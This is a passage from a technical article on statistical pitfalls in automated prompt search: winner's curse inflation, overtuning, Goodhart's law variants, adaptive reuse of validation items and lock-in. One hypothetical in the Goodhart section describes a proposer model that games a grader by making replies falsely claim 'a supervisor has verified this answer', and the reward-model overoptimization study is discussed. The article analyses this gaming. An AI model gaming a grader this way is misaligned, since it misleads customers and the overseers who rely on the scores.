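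Suppose every rewrite is 2 points worse than the current prompt, each round has four rewrites, and the noise is the same as in the last example. With 16 items, the loop accepts a rewrite in about 71% of rounds, and the average accepted rewrite appears to gain about 7 points. After 20 rounds, the loop has logged about 14 improvements, but the prompt has actually lost about 28 points of accuracy. With 256 items, the loop accepts a rewrite in 37% of rounds and loses about 15 points over the same 20 rounds.

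Hu and Tang compare this to an effect in population genetics, where slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance.

A real loop is unlikely to lose accuracy this steadily. The calculation assumes that rewrites stay equally harmful as the current prompt gets worse, but a bad prompt is usually easier to improve than a good one. It also assumes that each comparison uses new validation items, while most searches reuse the same ones.

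### How often rewrites help

Whether this matters in practice depends on how many rewrites are harmful. Hu and Tang could measure this in the exploratory runs where they scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. The table covers the runs that used their main software and had a model rewrite its own prompt. The last column is only illustrative because it applies the threshold formula with 16 items and a per-item variance of 0.1.

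| Model and task | First-round rewrites that helped | Later rewrites that helped | Average effect of later rewrites (points) | Spread s (points) | Gain needed with 16 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 100% | 8% | −13.5 | 7.1 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 0% | 4% | −10.0 | 8.2 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0% | 39% | −2.3 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 100% | 15% | −7.2 | 7.1 | 9 |
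| Qwen2.5-7B, Banking77 | 25% | 38% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 100% | 7% | −9.8 | 7.0 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 100% | 20% | −1.0 | 0.9 | 77 |

After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent. The first-round rate was often much higher because the seed prompt was a single short sentence, though each first-round figure rests on at most eight rewrites. The pattern was similar with a stronger proposer. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote prompts for the smallest model, 9% to 20% of its later rewrites helped.

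Hu and Tang also started the loop for Qwen3.5-4B from a good prompt instead of a one-line seed. On TREC, only 5% of the rewrites raised the score, and the average rewrite lowered it by 14 points. On Banking77, 45% of the rewrites raised the score, but only 5% raised it by more than 2 points.

The threshold can be high even when accepting a worse prompt would do little harm. For the 7-billion-parameter model on Banking77, the formula requires a gain of 35 points because the rewrites barely differ, but the average rewrite lowers the score by only 0.2 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model on TREC has a lower threshold, but accepting a worse prompt there can lower the score far more.

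Hu and Tang tested how the greedy rule handles such rewrites by replaying single decisions using fresh items from the held-out data. With 16 items, the rule accepted a rewrite in 44% of decisions, and 58% of the accepted rewrites were harmful. Averaged over all decisions, including those that kept the incumbent, accuracy fell by 0.47 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.82). With 64 items it rose by 0.24 points, though the interval included zero, and with 128 it rose by 0.50 points.

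Complete runs gave weaker evidence of harm. In the exploratory stage, greedy loops with 16 items made the smallest model's Banking77 prompt 5.4 points worse than the seed on average, but there were only three runs and the loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The decline did not replicate in the eight confirmatory runs, where the average loss was 0.6 points (standard error 0.7) and four runs ended below the seed. Validation scores in those eight runs still rose by 12.5 points on average, so score inflation was a much more reliable result than harm to the prompt.

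In other studies, too, the search sometimes returned a prompt no better than the initial one. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 runs returned an edited prompt. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of them, but test accuracy fell in three of those 12 and rose in the other nine. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), 17 of 54 runs failed to raise the target score on test items. Thirteen of those 17 were on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark where the initial prompt already scored about 91%. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), MIPROv2 left models below their baseline on chess puzzles more than half the time.

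These results can't show how much of the problem comes from noise in selecting prompts. A small drop on a test set can also be noise, and a search can fail because its proposer never generated a better prompt.

### Overtuning in hyperparameter search

The largest study of bad choices caused by noisy validation scores is about hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm that are chosen before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Like prompt search, hyperparameter search tries many configurations and keeps the one with the best validation score.

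Schneider, Bischl and Feurer call the loss from a bad choice "overtuning". They define it as the final incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any configuration that was the incumbent at some point in the search. They call the gap between a configuration's test error and its validation error "meta-overfitting", which corresponds to inflation.

Searches can be compared by their relative overtuning, which is overtuning divided by the largest improvement that any incumbent achieved over the starting configuration. Suppose a search starts with a test error of 20%, reaches 15% and ends at 16%. Its relative overtuning is 0.2, because it lost a fifth of its improvement. If it ends at 21%, its relative overtuning is 1.2, and the final configuration is worse than the starting one.

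The study re-analysed seven public collections of tuning results that included both validation and test scores. The configurations came from random search or a fixed grid. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and in 70% relative overtuning was below 0.1. But in about 10% it was above 1, meaning that the search ended with something worse than the default or the first configuration it tried. The FCNet collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of searches ended worse than they started.

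The 10% figure excludes the roughly 38.5% of searches that never improved on the starting configuration's test score by more than 0.001. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer left these out because calculating relative overtuning requires dividing by that improvement. The severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all searches, plus any excluded searches that also ended worse than they started.

They then looked for causes in 14,400 random searches, each with 500 configurations, on ten classification datasets. Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 cut the odds of any overtuning by about 47%. Replacing a single validation split with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation, which averages over 25 splits, cut them by about 38%. Longer searches had higher odds of overtuning, but the effect levelled off.

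In a separate comparison, Bayesian optimisation was slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but when it did, it lost a smaller share of its progress.

If a search draws prompt configurations at random and tests each on the same number of validation items, there is no reason to favor any of them beforehand, so the highest scorer is the best guess at the strongest one. Some searches still ended with a worse prompt than they started with, because a guess that is best on average can be wrong in a particular run.

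The 10% figure doesn't transfer to prompt search. Even with 500 observations and a single split, these searches had 100 validation items, more than many prompt searches use. The configurations were also drawn at random rather than rewritten from the incumbent, so they lacked the built-in disadvantage of most rewrites in Hu and Tang's later rounds. Both differences suggest that prompt search could do worse. But a one-line seed prompt is often much easier to beat than a sensible default configuration, so a prompt search that starts from one is less likely to end below its starting point.

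## How sampling noise relates to Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart noted that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The better-known wording, popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The EA Forum's entry on the law gives the example of a university that promotes researchers based on how many papers they publish. The researchers might then publish seriously flawed papers or split one paper into three.

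Prompt search makes the validation score a target, and with few validation items, the winning score is a poor estimate of true accuracy. This resembles Goodhart's law. A measure can fail for several reasons, and adding validation items fixes only some of them.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a proxy (what someone measures) can break its link to the goal (what they want). To see all four in prompt search, suppose the bank also uses one model to write replies to customers and a second, the grader, to mark them.

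Choosing a prompt for its lucky score is a case of regressional Goodhart. An inexact proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest proxy value also tends to pick a large positive error. Among the 50 equally good prompts, the winner scored 91% with a true accuracy of 70%, and the 21-point gap was entirely error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental Goodhart mechanism because it occurs with every inexact measure.

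Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its usual link with the goal no longer holds. For example, among replies of ordinary length, the more detailed ones may well be better, and the grader may give them higher marks. A search that keeps raising the marks could end with a prompt that asks for three pages of detail, which few customers would read.

Causal Goodhart involves a feature that correlates with success but does not cause it. Clear messages tend to get answers that are both confident and correct, so someone with few labels might use the model's stated confidence as a proxy for accuracy. A prompt that tells the model to claim 99% certainty would then raise the proxy without changing the answers.

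Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with a different goal. The usual example is a story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In prompt search, the second party could be a proposer whose only goal is high marks. It might have every reply end with "a supervisor has verified this answer" because the grader marks such replies higher. If a proposer without that goal wrote the same instruction by chance, the case would be harder to classify, but the bank would still get worse replies.

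The Banking77 score counts labels that match the right answer, so there is no grader to exploit. The inflation Hu and Tang measured there is mostly regressional.

### Rules that fit particular items

Some prompts contain rules that help with only a few inputs. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule, from a counting task, that tomatoes count as vegetables. A broader rule would tell the model to list every item before counting.

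Suppose a candidate prompt wins because it contains a rule about tomatoes and one validation item mentions them. If the proposer never saw the validation items, the candidate was lucky, and this is regressional Goodhart. If the proposer saw the item and wrote the rule to get it right, luck played little part. This is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart in which someone sets the measure directly. In the extreme case, a prompt could list the right answer to every validation item, score 100% and be no better than the seed prompt on new items.

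The winner's curse formula treats a candidate's errors on the validation items as random, so it would underestimate how inflated a prompt's score is if the prompt was written with the answers in view. GEPA and MIPROv2 avoid this problem when they have separate training items to draw their text from. A larger validation set helps whether or not the prompt was written with the answers in view, because a rule for one of n items changes the score by only 1/n.

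### Goal plus noise

The simplest model of regressional Goodhart writes the proxy M as the goal G plus an independent error ξ:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

In prompt search, G is a candidate's true accuracy, M is its validation score and ξ is the luck of the validation items. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove what to expect of the goal when G and ξ both follow normal distributions. If the error averages zero and the goal averages μ, then

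$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\,(m-\mu).$$

The fraction works like the shrinkage factor in Hu and Tang's model. Suppose the true accuracies in a pool of prompts average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each prompt is scored on 20 items. The noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the fraction is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. A prompt that scores 90% has an expected true accuracy of 74%. Each additional right answer adds 5 points to the score and 1 point to the expected true accuracy.

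The fraction is never negative, so selecting from more candidates still helps, though by less and less. With 100 items per prompt, the best of 50 candidates from this pool would score about 85% and have an expected true accuracy of 78%. The best of 500 would score about 91%, with an expected true accuracy of 81%. The inflation grows from 7 points to over 9, but expected true accuracy still rises.

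The score is much less useful for telling the top candidates apart. Its correlation with true accuracy is 0.74 across the whole pool but only 0.32 among the top 1% of scorers, because their scores are all similar and luck explains much of the order. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal noise this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because stricter selection still improves the goal even as the correlation disappears.

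A greedy search can still lose accuracy under normal noise, because the best of several harmful rewrites may be worse than the incumbent.

### Noise with heavy tails

With other kinds of noise, a higher score can point to a worse candidate. This depends on the tail of the noise distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They become rare very quickly in a normal distribution and more slowly in a power law, whose heavy tail makes huge errors unusual but not negligible.

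Suppose a metric has no upper limit, and half the candidates have a true score of 65 points and the other half 75. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 points in both columns of the table. The heavy-tailed noise follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls off like a power law.

| Score | Odds that the candidate is a 75, normal noise | Odds that it is a 75, heavy-tailed noise |
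|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.7 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 90 | 7.4 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 100 | 20 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 150 | 3,000 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 200 | 440,000 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

A candidate needs an error of 125 points to score 200 if it is worth 75, and an error of 135 if it is worth 65. Under normal noise, the larger error is far less likely than the smaller one. Under heavy-tailed noise, the two are almost equally likely, so a score of 200 indicates an extreme error but little about the candidate's worth. A search that then preferred the candidate scoring 200 to one scoring 80 would be choosing the one with the lower expected value.

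El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several cases of this kind, starting with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the noise is exponential, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's but lighter than a power law's, the expected goal rises and then levels off. They call this weak Goodhart, since further optimisation is useless but harmless. In strong Goodhart, which occurs when the noise follows a power law, the expected goal rises, then falls back to the average of the unselected pool, and the correlation among top scorers turns negative for a while. If the goal also has a heavy tail, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the proxy is an excellent guide at the extremes, because the highest scores usually come from exceptional candidates.

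In these examples, independent noise can at worst make the winner no better on average than a random pick. The winner can be worse than that only if the noise depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the error averages zero for every candidate but has the heaviest tails for the worst candidates. As selection gets stricter, the winner's expected goal value falls without limit.

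### Accuracy scores have no heavy tail

The error in an accuracy score is bounded because the score lies between 0 and 1. A prompt with a true accuracy of 70%, for example, can't score more than 30 points above it. Binomial noise also resembles normal noise in the relevant respect. When every candidate is tested on the same number of items, each additional right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the better prompt by a fixed factor (about 1.6 in the earlier example of 65% and 75% prompts). Ordinary sampling noise in an accuracy score is therefore benign in Majka and El-Mhamdi's sense.

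The noise depends somewhat on the goal, since a prompt with 50% accuracy has a noisier score than one with 90%. That isn't enough to reverse the ranking when all prompts are tested on the same number of items. Unequal numbers of items can reverse it, as with the prompt that got 9 out of 10 right and was probably worse than the one that got 170 out of 200. A search that tests weak candidates on few items and then compares raw averages gives its worst candidates the noisiest scores, which is a mild version of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case.

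Metrics with no upper limit need more care. If the bank scored prompts by the money they saved, a single huge case could determine the average, so the table's heavy-tailed column would be the better guide.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also treat normal errors that are correlated with the goal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. For each point of proxy, the expected goal then changes by

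$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}.$$

This is negative when c is below −a, which is possible only if the error varies more than the goal, as it often does with small validation sets. In the earlier example with 16 items, the noise had a standard deviation of 5.6 points and the true gains only 2.5. But the luck of randomly drawn items averages zero for good and bad prompts alike, so c is zero and the sign can't flip. With a flawed grader, c need not be zero. If the grader gives a large bonus for flattery, and the prompts that produce the most flattery are also the least accurate, c can be negative enough that higher marks indicate worse replies.

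### When the true reward fell

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of a proxy becoming harmful, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues studied how optimising the reward model's score affects how well the chatbot's answers match people's real preferences. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements.

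They then optimised against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins, much as a prompt search picks among fixed candidates. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve fitted

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where R is the gold score relative to the unoptimised model, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000, so the fit wasn't merely a curve drawn through known points.

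Independent normal noise can't produce such a peak, because under the goal-plus-noise formula the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different form or another mechanism contributed. They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, meaning that as optimisation went on, the answers became less like those in the proxy's training data, where its scores were most reliable. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from heavy-tailed errors.

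The experiment also makes noise and flaws harder to distinguish. Proxies trained on more comparisons led to better gold scores, so part of the problem was limited data for building the measure. But once trained, a proxy would have given the same wrong score to the same answer every time. Repeating the measurement therefore could not have averaged out its mistakes, whereas adding validation items averages out noise in an accuracy score.

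### Telling noise from a flawed metric

A search can separate the two problems by splitting the gap between a prompt's validation score and its real usefulness:

$$\text{score} - \text{usefulness} = (\text{score} - \text{true accuracy}) + (\text{true accuracy} - \text{usefulness}).$$

True accuracy here means the average score on new items from the same source, graded the same way. The first bracketed term comes from the particular validation items used and shrinks towards zero as their number grows, while the second stays the same however many items the search uses.

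Suppose a prompt for writing replies scores 90% on 20 validation messages but 76% on 600 new messages with the same grader. Staff read the replies to the new messages and find only 60% acceptable. Of the 30-point gap between 90% and 60%, about 14 points come from the small validation set and 16 from the grader.

| Problem | Do new items from the same source reveal it? | Does a larger validation set reduce it? |
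|---|---|---|
| Lucky score | Yes | Yes |
| Rules written for validation items | Yes | Yes |
| Labels that are wrong in a consistent way | No | No |
| Grader that rewards the wrong thing | No | No |
| Task that changes after the search | No | No |

In Hu and Tang's first-round results, the overstatement almost disappeared when the validation set grew from 16 items to 256, as expected from sampling noise. With a flawed grader, the same increase would bring the validation and held-out scores together, but both could still be far from what customers think. The larger set could even do harm, because a less noisy score makes it easier for the search to find prompts that exploit the flaw.

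Choosing the option with the best proxy score can give a poor result even when the proxy and the goal are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose test underestimated how strongly past content would shape users' preferences. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the test and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best test result reached a goal value of 986, while the best available was 56,539. The simulation didn't sample test items, so more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

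Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, similarly distinguish estimation error, which comes from finite data, from misspecification, where the objective itself is wrong. They treat both as routes to Goodhart failure and argue that strong optimisation is dangerous unless someone can describe the discrepancy mathematically. The error in an accuracy score on randomly drawn items has a known and benign distribution, the binomial. Their warning applies more strongly to graders, whose errors have no known distribution.

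### Good on the source task, worse on harder ones

A prompt can also do well on new items from the same source and still fail on the task that matters. Fu and colleagues call this "prompt distributional overfitting". They searched for prompts on two logic puzzles with three objects, one about working out an order and one about tracking swaps, then tested the prompts on versions with five and seven objects.

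TextGrad, an earlier method that rewrites prompts using a language model's criticism, raised held-out accuracy on both three-object puzzles, from 91.0% to 92.2% and from 84.5% to 89.8%. On the seven-object versions, average accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. The prompt grew from 41 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 351.

The harder puzzles may not have caused the drop. The three-object results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which also ran the prompts during the search, while the seven-object results come from two other models. The search may have fitted the prompts to Qwen2.5-7B rather than to three-object puzzles. The drop is also small, and another method, REVOLVE, scored slightly above the starting prompt on the same seven-object test.

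Fu and colleagues' own method, TextReg, discards feedback that applies only to particular examples and pushes the proposer towards short, general rules. Its prompts were about 2 points less accurate than TextGrad's on the three-object puzzles, but 5 to 9 points more accurate on the harder versions, averaged over four test models. If those averages are right, a search that compared the two prompts on unlimited three-object puzzles would choose TextGrad's. With a small validation set, it would sometimes choose TextReg's by luck. To make the better choice reliably, it would need puzzles like those the prompt will be used on.

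### Is small-sample overfitting an instance of Goodhart's law?

Several researchers consider overfitting an instance of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues describe it as a special case in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples and the goal includes doing well on new ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also see it as an instance, though they say it isn't yet clear how to use their analysis to predict overfitting. Overfitting also fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which requires only that optimisation causes the statistical link between proxy and goal to collapse. In the pool of prompts above, selection alone cut that correlation from 0.74 to 0.32.

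The argument against calling sampling noise an example of Goodhart's law is that Goodhart described a different problem. When a central bank acts on a statistical pattern, people change their behavior and the pattern breaks. Choosing a prompt on 20 messages doesn't change how the bank's customers behave. The bank still wants accuracy, and 600 new messages will measure it as well after the search as before. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed.

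Ordinary sampling noise makes the top score in a pool of similar candidates too high, but the top scorer is still the best choice. The popular version of Goodhart's law suggests instead that optimising a measure eventually backfires.

"Regressional Goodhart" is an accurate term for a validation score that is high by luck. The broader term "Goodhart's law" is less useful because it may lead someone to replace a sound metric when they only needed 200 more labelled messages.

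## What changes when the same examples are reused

A validation score is a fresh measurement only if the validation items did not influence the prompt. In a loop that runs for 20 rounds on the same 16 messages, only the first round is sure to meet that condition. After that, the incumbent may be a prompt that won on those messages, and every new candidate is a rewrite of it. Scoring new candidates on items whose earlier results shaped them is called adaptive reuse. The winner's curse inflates the winning score even without adaptive reuse, but adaptive reuse can make the inflation much larger.

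### A list of prompts fixed in advance

Scoring many prompts on the same items isn't adaptive if all the prompts existed before the scoring began, as with the 250 GSM8K prompts that Schneider and colleagues built. A simple guarantee applies to a fixed list like this.

For a single prompt, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the score misses the true accuracy by more than some distance ε:

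$$\Pr\left(|\hat{p} - p| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With K prompts, the probability that at least one score misses by more than ε is at most K times as large. This step is the union bound. It works because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Setting the total to δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

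For 250 prompts and δ = 0.05, ε is about 21 points with 100 items and 6 points with 1,319, the number Schneider and colleagues used. So there is at least a 95% probability that all 250 scores, including the winner's, are within ε of the prompts' true accuracy. The typical error is smaller. If all 250 prompts were 70% accurate and had independent scores, the winner's score would be inflated by about 13 points on average with 100 items, according to the winner's curse formula.

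The number of prompts has little effect on the bound because it appears inside a logarithm. With a million prompts, the bound at 100 items would rise from 21 points to 30.

The search can use earlier scores to choose the next prompt from the list, because the bound covers the whole list. MIPROv2 does this. In Hu and Tang's runs, it chose among 16 instructions, for which the bound is 11 points with 256 items. The guarantee no longer holds when a search writes a new prompt after seeing some scores, because that prompt wasn't on the list.

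### How random guesses can score 97%

Suppose the bank has 100 messages, each labelled urgent or not urgent. Someone who has never read them submits 1,000 labellings, flipping a coin for every message, and learns only each labelling's score. Most score between 45% and 55%. They discard every labelling that scored 50% or less and take a majority vote of the rest for each message. On average, the vote gets about 97 of the 100 messages right.

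The surviving labellings average about 54% accuracy, so each has a 54% chance of being right on any one message, instead of 50%. One such labelling is almost useless by itself, but there are about 460 of them, and a vote among that many independent guesses, each right slightly more than half the time, is rarely wrong. On new messages, the coin flips contain no information about the correct labels, so the vote would be right half the time.

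Blum and Hardt described this attack in a 2015 paper on competition leaderboards, which also proposed a remedy called the Ladder. Like the reusable holdout, another remedy from that year, the Ladder limits how much the scores reveal. The table compares the attack with picking the best from a fixed list of random labellings.

| Random labellings | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote |
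|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 57% |
| 100 | 62% | 72% |
| 250 | 64% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 97% |

Going from 100 labellings to 1,000 adds 4 points to the best single score and 25 points to the vote. For the best single labelling, the error grows with the square root of ln K. For the vote, the expected score is roughly

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{K}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + 0.23\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}},$$

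where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second expression holds while K is well below n. The error therefore grows with the square root of K itself, until the vote is right on nearly everything.

No prompt optimiser does this on purpose, but a proposer that combines rules from several high-scoring prompts does a mild version of it, since those prompts scored well partly because their rules happened to suit the validation items.

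### Two routes from the validation items to the prompt

In GEPA, the validation items influence new prompts only through their scores. Other optimisers also let the proposer read the items, as Hu and Tang's loop did in the exploratory stage. From the second round on, the optimiser in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* gives GPT-5 every validation item that the model's last revision fixed or broke, along with the right answer. A score of 12 out of 16 doesn't show which items were wrong, but a proposer that sees an item and its answer can write them straight into a rule.

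*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* includes a small test of how much this could matter. The task was to decide whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay under US law. Accuracy on the 64 test items rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the optimiser couldn't see them, and reached 95.3% when it received them as feedback. This was a single run with an early version of the optimiser, with no third set of items to show how much of the extra gain was real. Some of it could be, because the optimiser also had more examples to learn from.

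Scores alone can cause substantial inflation. In the confirmatory stage of Hu and Tang's experiments, the proposer never read a validation item, but the incumbent still fitted the validation set more closely as the rounds went on. The table shows, in points, the incumbent's inflation minus the seed prompt's inflation on the same items.

| Validation items | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
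|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

In the exploratory stage, the figures for rounds 11 to 20 were 16.5, 7.3 and 2.5 points. These are only slightly higher than in the other stage, and the differences are within the noise. The two stages also used different held-out items and a different mix of models and tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that hiding the items from the proposer removes only a small part of the problem, at least when the proposer sees just four failures a round.

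Hu and Tang used the winner's curse formula to predict how much the optimisers GEPA and MIPROv2 would overstate their gains, treating each one's pool of prompts as a fixed list. For MIPROv2, whose pool is fixed, the overstatement was 0.6 to 1.3 times the prediction. GEPA's pool grows during the search, and its overstatement was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction in the settings where the overstatement was large. GEPA's higher ratios are consistent with adaptive reuse increasing the overstatement, but the formula is too rough to show that reuse was the cause.

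### Looking for copied items

If a proposer can read validation items, its crudest way to overfit is to paste them into the prompt. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports a check for such copying, which searched 19 final prompts from 2026 for any run of eight words that also appeared in the benchmark's training or test files.

Sixteen of the 19 prompts had no such overlap. The other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase ("the set of all finite subsets of R") or a pattern of True/False answer options. The phrase occurs only in the test file, which the optimiser was never given, so the optimiser can't have copied it from its feedback.

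This is reassuring about word-for-word copying but little else. Two of the 19 were starting prompts that the search had left unchanged, so they couldn't contain copied items. The optimiser was also strictly instructed not to reuse any scenario it had seen, even with the names changed, and an optimiser without those instructions might behave differently. Most importantly, the check can't detect paraphrases. A rule that tomatoes count as vegetables could come directly from one validation item without sharing eight words with it.

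One of the prompts that passed the check still scored far higher on the validation set than on the test set. On the hearsay task with GPT-4.1 Mini, validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, while test accuracy rose from 71.4% to 73.5%. The text added to the prompt was a six-step legal procedure with no copied items. Both gains are noisy, with only 25 validation items and 49 test items, but a prompt can fit its validation set without quoting it.

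### Lock-in

Reusing the same examples also makes it hard to replace a current best prompt that got lucky. Suppose that prompt has a true accuracy of 70% but scores 85% on the validation set by luck. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 75% that scores exactly that looks 10 points worse, so the search rejects it even though it is 5 points better.

The error in a measured gain is the rewrite's inflation minus the incumbent's. If the incumbent's score is inflated by 15 points, a rewrite with no inflation must be more than 15 points better to outscore it. The required improvement is smaller if the rewrite keeps the wording that happened to suit those items, because it then keeps some of the inflation. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

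Lock-in helps when most rewrites are harmful. The loop in the earlier example, which accepted about 14 harmful rewrites in 20 rounds and lost 28 points, used new validation items every round. That can't happen on a reused set, because each accepted rewrite has to raise the validation score by at least one item. A loop whose first prompt gets 10 out of 16 items right can accept at most six rewrites. Hu and Tang's confirmatory loops accepted about two rewrites per run with 16 items and almost five with 256.

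The best evidence for lock-in is how much the gains from accepted rewrites were overstated. With 16 items, gains over an already selected incumbent were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points in Hu and Tang's model, which assumes fresh items. With 64 items the figures were 1.9 and 3.7, and with 256 they were 0.5 and 1.1. Lock-in should make the overstatement smaller, because the incumbent's inflated score lowers every gain measured against it.

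Something similar happened when a loop rejected every rewrite in its first round and replaced the seed prompt later. With 16 items, the measured gain from those later replacements was 6.3 points too high, compared with 9.6 in the model. The error was probably smaller because seeds that survive a round tend to be the ones that were lucky on those items. There were only ten such cases, though, so the difference could be chance.

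It is harder to tell whether lock-in also blocks good rewrites. In the exploratory runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out items, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the validation set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on the held-out items fell much less, from 50% to 16%. Nearly all of those late held-out gains were smaller than 1.8 points, which is about the standard error of the held-out measurement, so they could be real improvements that the loop missed or just noise. If only gains above 1.8 points count, the held-out share fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the validation share.

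An obvious way to remove lock-in is to draw a new validation set every round. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items, and the loop did worse:

| Validation set | Accepted rewrites in three runs | Share that were harmful | Final held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same items every round | 16 | 25% | 21.3 |
| New items every round | 33 | 39% | 14.4 |

This fits the idea that reuse protects the incumbent from harmful rewrites, but it is weak evidence. The trial covered one model on one task, with three runs per arm, and the difference in the harmful share was far from significant (p = 0.36). Redrawing the set also changed which failures the proposer saw, and the runs with new items had fewer usable rewrites per round (2.3 against 3.1). Hu and Tang don't claim to have isolated lock-in as the cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that redrawing the validation set to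 avoid inflated scores will also produce a better prompt.

### Searches that learn only which prompt won

The majority-vote attack shows how severe overfitting from adaptive reuse can be, but most prompt searches extract far less information from the validation set. *Evolutionary Pre-Prompt Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Videau, Leite and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound for searches that receive only the results of comparisons.

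Their method, EPPO, searches for the best worked examples to put in a prompt. At each step, it compares a few candidates and tells the search only which one won. Suppose there are two candidates per step and the search's random choices are fixed in advance. The first comparison has two possible results, so the second step has two possible versions, the third has four, and so on. After b comparisons, the search can have reached at most 2^b different final prompts. Someone could in principle have written out all of them before looking at a single validation item, so the union bound applies again. With κ candidates per step, the list has κ^b prompts, and

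$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln\kappa + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 100 two-way comparisons, 500 items and δ = 0.05, the bound for the adaptive search is 27 points. Random search draws 100 prompts without feedback and keeps the best, so its list has only 100 prompts and its bound is 9 points. The adaptive search's bound grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, as the effect of the majority-vote attack does with the number of labellings.

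The experiments with LLaMA2-70B, a model from 2023, partly followed this pattern. When prompts contained 12 or 16 worked examples and were scored on about 500 maths problems from GSM8K, test accuracy fell as the search went on. Random search showed no such decline. When Videau and colleagues used the full GSM8K training set, roughly 16 times as large, accuracy did not decline up to 150 comparisons. The bound for 150 comparisons and about 7,500 items is around 8 points.

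The bound can't explain why prompts with more worked examples overfitted more, because it depends on the number of comparisons and not on what is in the prompt. It is also very loose. In each round of Hu and Tang's loop, either one of the four rewrites wins or the incumbent stays, so twenty rounds can lead to 5^20 prompts, or about 95 trillion. For the confirmatory runs, where the validation items affected only which prompt won each round, the bound with 256 items is 26 points, while the measured figure in late rounds was 1.7. With 16 items, the bound is above 100 points and therefore uninformative, while the measured figure was 13.6.

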